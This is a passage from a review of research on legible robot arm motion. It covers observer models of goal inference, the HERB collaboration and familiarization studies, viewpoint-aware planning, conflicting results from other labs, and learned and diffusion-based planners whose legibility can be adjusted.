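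The formula also makes Dragan's defence of the cap more precise. If the whole trajectory costs at most β, the cost so far plus the lowest remaining cost can never exceed β. The odds of "something else" against the true goal therefore stay at or below w · exp(β − V_GR(S)) throughout the movement. In the example, a cap of 7 keeps them below 0.075. The approximation is still rough, because a detour near the end uses up as much of β as one near the beginning, although the early one leaves the observer in doubt for longer.

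Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an office robot delivering coffee, watched by a manager who thinks it may be delivering either coffee or mail. The older definition can favour a path that rules out mail completely. Under their definition, the manager may conclude from the same path that the robot is doing neither.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, change the observer's confidence without adding a hypothesis. Their formula keeps the goals in the same order but moves their probabilities closer together as the behaviour becomes less efficient. They wanted to correct a fault in some existing goal recognisers, whose confidence rises as an agent behaves less rationally. In one of their examples, an agent walks in a loop back to the same cell, and a widely used formula by Ramirez and Geffner raises the leading goal's probability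 from 0.969 to 0.984. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula would leave the probability unchanged, which is better but still does not account for the loop.

The follow-up study gives some support to both repairs. At β = 320, most people apparently still picked the right goal but with less confidence, which is consistent with Masters and Sardina's formula. However, only the extra hypothesis directly explains why they believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal.

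### Choosing β

The value of 40 is meaningful only in the scene in which Dragan and Srinivasa tested it. The costs change with the unit of distance, and following the same path in half the time doubles them. The 2013 and 2014 papers do not give the cost of the straight path, so a reader cannot convert 40 into a multiple of it.

The experiment also suggests that the scale of the costs did not match people's expectations. If exp(−C) described those expectations literally, a path with a cost of 40 would be nearly 500 million times less probable than one with a cost of 20, yet viewers understood both well. An observer model that included "something else" would need a realistic scale for C as well as a value for w, both fitted to people's behaviour. Setting a cap by trial is much easier, which is probably the best practical argument for it.

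In 2014, Dragan and Srinivasa listed the choice of β as an open challenge. They suggested that a robot could learn the value from its user, or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is, as measured by the legibility score of the predictable path. They also thought that human motion would need a smaller β, because viewers of the human actor in the March study seemed to lose confidence over small oddities in the motion.

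Researchers have not settled on one way to make this trade-off. Yammanuru and colleagues list the balance between legibility and efficiency as one way current planners differ. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) repeats the warning that large deviations from expected motion may make a robot less predictable. It recommends that a robot yield or ask for clarification when its movement cannot resolve the ambiguity.

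## Collaboration with people and later planners for legible motion, 2014 to 2026

The viewers who tested the June 2013 planner only had to watch a dot move across a screen and guess where it was going. A person working beside a real robot has their own job to do and can look away. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues in 2015, reported an experiment in which 18 people filled tea orders together with the robot HERB.

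### Filling tea orders with a robot

In each round, HERB fetched four coloured cups, one per order, and the person gathered the ingredients for each cup's colour. The first two cups came from a front pair and the last two from a back pair, so people had to infer the goal only in the first and third orders. The cups stood far apart in the first order. The third order was the main test because the cups were close together and farther from the robot.

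Everyone did the round three times, with HERB using a different type of motion each time. Predictable motion minimised squared velocity, and legible motion came from the 2013 planner. "Functional" motion came from a random-sampling planner that only had to reach the cup without a collision. All the movements took the same amount of time.

In the third order, people identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. The first order showed no difference. This fits the observer model, in which a straight reach already reveals the goal when the cups are far apart.

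The total time to complete the order did not differ significantly (p = .27). Some people who recognised the cup early looked back at the robot to check, and so lost some of the time they had gained. But legible motion probably did save most people some time. Fifteen of the 18 finished sooner with it, and a sign test on that count gives a p of about .008. The published p-value may understate the evidence because its statistic, F(2,51), has the degrees of freedom of an analysis that treats the 54 measurements as coming from 54 different people. Comparing each person with themselves would give 34 instead of 51.

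Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible program, where random choice among the three would give six on average. But they did not rate it significantly higher than predictable motion on fluency, trust or comfort. Functional motion did much worse than either, but Dragan and colleagues had generated several functional trajectories and used the one with the lowest legibility score, so the result is weak evidence about typical functional motion. One participant complained that the robot "tricked me".

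Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the straight reach, contrary to the definitions. Their ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (r = .91), and some mistakenly recalled the straight reach as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues think that people who find a motion easy to work with come to believe they had expected it. They cite the small online follow-up described earlier, in which most viewers with no task chose the straight reach, as evidence that the task causes this. If they are right, asking people after a shared task how predictable a robot was does not measure predictability in the 2013 sense.

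In her thesis, Dragan calls the task contrived and notes that four orders are very few. With more experience of the robot, people would learn how it moves and need less exaggeration. They might still need some, since people exaggerate their movements for one another despite a lifetime of watching human movement.

### Familiarity, pointing and viewpoint

The laboratory had meanwhile been working on the assumptions behind the observer model. The expected cost C was the most troublesome, because the people interviewed about HERB had each expected something different. One answer was to keep the robot's C and change what the observer expected. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa showed 25 people 13 videos of HERB reaching for a bottle at different places on a table. Before and after watching the videos, participants imagined HERB's reach in each of six test situations,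 then picked the video that matched it from three candidates.

Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, but not in situations at the edge of the table that the examples had left out. A second group, who watched a less natural motion in which HERB used its shoulder more and its wrist less, improved only from 34% to 48%. Showing further groups 21 or 29 examples of this motion did not help, and accuracy was lowest with 29. It seems people can learn some of a robot's C if the motion is fairly natural to begin with.

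Familiarity also brought a risk of over-trust. Sixteen people stood beside HERB, as close as they thought safe, before and after watching the videos. Afterwards they stood about 7 inches closer on average, and half were then within reach of the arm. The increase in over-trust was only marginally significant (p = .059). Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages people from standing too close.

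Pointing needed a different C, because a pointing gesture conveys its target through a pose. Holladay and Dragan, in *Legible Robot Pointing* (2014, with Srinivasa), imagined rays spreading from the robot's finger like the beam of a torch. For a pose P and an object G, the cost is

C_G(P) = 1 − R_G(P) + (λ/M) ‖S − P‖²

R_G is the share of rays that hit the object, with more weight on those near the finger's axis. The last term is the effort of moving from the starting pose S. M is a scaling constant, and λ sets how much effort matters. Bayes' rule then turns the costs into a probability for each object, as in the 2013 method. The effort term is the same for every object and cancels, as the cost of the path so far does for a reach. The planner will therefore move the arm any distance for a clearer gesture, and Holladay and Dragan point out that a trust region could limit this too.

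They showed 80 people a single image each of HERB pointing at one of two bottles. With the legible pose people named the right bottle more often (p < .001) and more confidently. The camera position mattered a great deal for the ordinary pose: moving it to the other side of the robot changed the average confidence score by 3.85 points, against 0.25 for the legible pose. (Confident wrong answers counted as negative.)

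In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa added the observer's position to the model. They project the trajectory onto the flat image the observer sees and compute C there. Someone sitting beside the robot may hardly see a swing to the right, but the farther bottle appears higher in their image, so the planner exaggerates upwards. The same motion is less legible to an observer who sees everything, so two people in different seats may need different motions.

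They also handled a blocked line of sight. While the robot is hidden, the modelled observer averages over the places where it could be. Changing the hidden part of the path cannot affect this average, so the gradient there is zero and the planner exaggerates the motion where people can see it.

In the occlusion test, with 94 usable responses, a dot passed behind a screen with a small window. The new planner steered the dot past the window, and viewers found this significantly more legible (p = .010). The viewpoint test, with 196 responses, also favoured the new planner (p = .040), but the scores of both trajectories dropped late in the movement. As the dot came down from its upward swing, several viewers thought it was changing goals. Viewers can evidently have doubts similar to the late fall in modelled probability in the two-goal example, so that fall may not be simply a flaw of the formula.

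The result for a simulated seven-joint arm is less encouraging. Viewers picked the right goal 44% of the time when the planner allowed for their viewpoint and 20% when it did not. That is a large improvement, but if the scene held two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, guessing would have given about 50%. The motion planned for an observer who could see everything misled people, and the corrected motion only stopped misleading most of them. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that arm motion alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest adding head and torso movements.

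### When a straight reach does as well

Other laboratories have found curved reaches less helpful. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues at Rutgers studied reaches by Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Thirty people sat near the robot and turned a pointer toward whichever cup they thought it was reaching for. There were fifteen cups in a row, and ten served as targets. Each person saw 150 eight-second reaches, covering five kinds of path, and the researchers measured when the pointer entered the target zone for the last time.

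People answered fastest when the hand travelled straight to the cup and pointed at it all the way. They were second fastest when the hand pointed but followed a curved path. The authors treat this as a difference from the 2013 findings, but their pairwise tests show no significant difference between the two paths. The effect of the hand's orientation is much clearer. When the hand followed the same straight path but pointed down at the table, people took significantly longer to settle on the cup in all three blocks of trials.

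Zhao and colleagues suspect that curves confuse people when there are many targets. This is consistent with the 2013 model, whose planner would have made the reach to a cup with neighbours on both sides much straighter, as with the middle one of three goals. The researchers designed the curves in this experiment themselves, so the result is evidence against exaggerating by a fixed rule in a crowded scene, but it does not test the planner.

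They also found that the shortest path in joint angles was generally the least legible of the five kinds. This is more of a problem for the 2013 demonstration on a seven-joint arm, which computed C on the joint angles. The hand often overshot the cup and came back. Practice helped, but this path remained less legible than the straight pointing one. People seem to follow the hand's path through the room, which a cost on joint angles does not capture.

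Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, first asked 14 participants to reach for one of two bottles, once while the experimenter ignored them and once while he watched and they tried to make their choice clear. When they tried to be clear, participants took longer to reach, 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and opened their hand fully earlier in the reach. Many changed how they grasped the bottle. Few exaggerated the path noticeably, though the video could not have shown deviations of a centimetre or two.

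The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm in all 16 combinations, and 30 viewers guessed its target. The score was the share of the video that a viewer watched before guessing correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower is better. The average was 0.53 with no cues. Exaggeration alone gave the worst result, 0.63, and all four cues together gave the best, 0.44. In the published averages, adding exaggeration worsened the score by 0.08 to 0.10 in every comparison without a change of grasp, but improved it slightly in three of the four comparisons with one.

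Kebüde and colleagues suggest that poor depth cues from the single camera may explain the result. That may be part of the reason, but the camera faced the robot across the table, and Nikolaidis and colleagues expect a sideways swing to work well from that viewpoint. The layouts may matter more. In one of the three, one object stood directly behind the other. The 2013 model gives a sideways swing no value in that layout, because the swing brings the hand no closer to one object than to the other. The researchers also based the exaggerated path on one participant's movements and did not optimise it for each layout.

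| Study | What people saw | Possible targets | Measure | Effect of a curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and colleagues | HERB, in person | Two cups in the test order | Time to infer the cup | 33% faster than a straight reach |
| Zhao and colleagues | Baxter, in person | Row of 15 cups | Time until the pointer settled | No significant difference if the hand pointed at the cup |
| Kebüde and colleagues | Simulated arm, on video | Two objects | Share of video watched, with a penalty for errors | Worse alone; slightly better in most cases with a changed grasp |

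These results do not contradict each other outright. Only the 2015 study used the 2013 planner, and it tested the kind of scene for which exaggeration should help most. The other two studies show that a curved path does not reliably signal the goal by itself, and that people also infer the goal from the hand. The formalism can account for the hand. Dragan also applied it to HERB's fingers, and the planner opened the hand wider than necessary to show that the robot would take the larger object. But nobody had fitted C to what people infer from a hand's orientation.

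In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues compared several methods and found that their ranking depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. According to Kebüde and colleagues, simple, straight motions in that study could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was. In *A flexible optimization-based method for synthesizing intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2018), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues built a planner that can optimise for different theories of how viewers interpret motion. They report better collaboration than with earlier methods, including the state of the art at the time.

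### Learning the observer model

If the right C depends on the robot, the scene and the viewer, writing it by hand looks unpromising. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) proposed learning the observer model from data that researchers already collect when they test a planner, namely videos of a robot's movements and the goals people guessed.

A neural network takes a position on the trajectory, measured relative to a goal, and scores how strongly that position suggests the goal. The method adds up these scores along the trajectory for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities match how often people chose each goal. A planner can then use the network in place of a hand-written model. Because the network's input excludes the rest of the scene, it can handle new arrangements and numbers of goals without retraining.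 Methods that learn the robot's movements directly often need new data for such changes.

This model uses every position the robot has passed through, not only the start and present positions as the 2013 formula does. It still ignores the order of those positions.

Wallkötter and colleagues trained the network on randomly generated reaches of a simulated arm and compared it with a method that learns from rankings of trajectories. Their method learned better models from less data. The labels came from existing hand-written models, including the 2013 one, and no people took part. The experiments therefore show that the network can imitate the formulas it was meant to replace, but not whether it would predict human guesses any better.

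### Adjusting how much the motion reveals

The 2013 planner always makes the goal as clear as its cap on trajectory cost allows. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) let the user choose how clearly the motion shows the goal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The user may want efficient motion when time is short, or motion that hides the goal when the robot is playing against a person.

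The Legibility Modulator system uses two diffusion models, neural networks that learn to turn random noise step by step into something resembling their training examples. The first produces a coarse path with the requested legibility, and the second turns that path into robot actions. The training paths are smooth curves that deviate from a straight line to the target in many places. The system ranks the curves for each target by legibility and rescales the ranks to run from −1 to 1.

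Shi and colleagues keep the form of the 2013 legibility score but use the logarithm of the true goal's probability. They replace the observer model with a bell curve around each object, so that the closer the hand is to an object, the more probable that object becomes:

P(G | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − G‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the hand's position and σ is the width of the bell curve. With the squared-velocity cost, the 2013 value function also grows with the squared distance to the goal, so the two formulas give identical probabilities, with 1/σ² in place of λ, if the start is equally far from every object and the objects are equally likely beforehand. When one object is nearer to the start, the 2013 formula corrects for the difference in distance, whereas the bell curves favour the nearer object before the robot has moved.

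In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, Shi and colleagues set the scale to 1 and compared their system with an ordinary diffusion planner and with Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 system that imitates the most legible demonstrations. All three reached the block every time. One measure adds up the squared distance from the wrong block, with more weight on early moments, so a higher score means a clearer separation:

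| Reach to the red block | Ordinary diffusion planner | Legibility Diffuser | Legibility Modulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 1.54 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Three dimensions | 3.05 | 3.85 | 3.88 |

The new system therefore matches the older one at full legibility and also makes the degree of legibility adjustable. In the three-dimensional task, the authors' own legibility measure improved steadily as they raised the setting.

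A setting of 0 on the scale corresponds to the middle rank among the training curves. It is meant to give the most predictable motion, but the middle-ranked curve need not be the straight path. A setting of −1 corresponds to the lowest-ranked curve, which makes the true goal least probable. The authors call this "maximally ambiguous", but with two blocks such a curve suggests the wrong one. Dragan's thesis treats ambiguity and exaggerating toward a decoy as separate strategies for deception. A robot meant to keep its goal private without misleading anyone would need a setting somewhere between −1 and 0.

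The system also has no counterpart to β. The range of its training curves limits the exaggeration in practice, but that range isn't based on what viewers will accept, and wider swings always score better on the distance measure in the table. Shi and colleagues tested the system only in simulation and left trials with people to future work.
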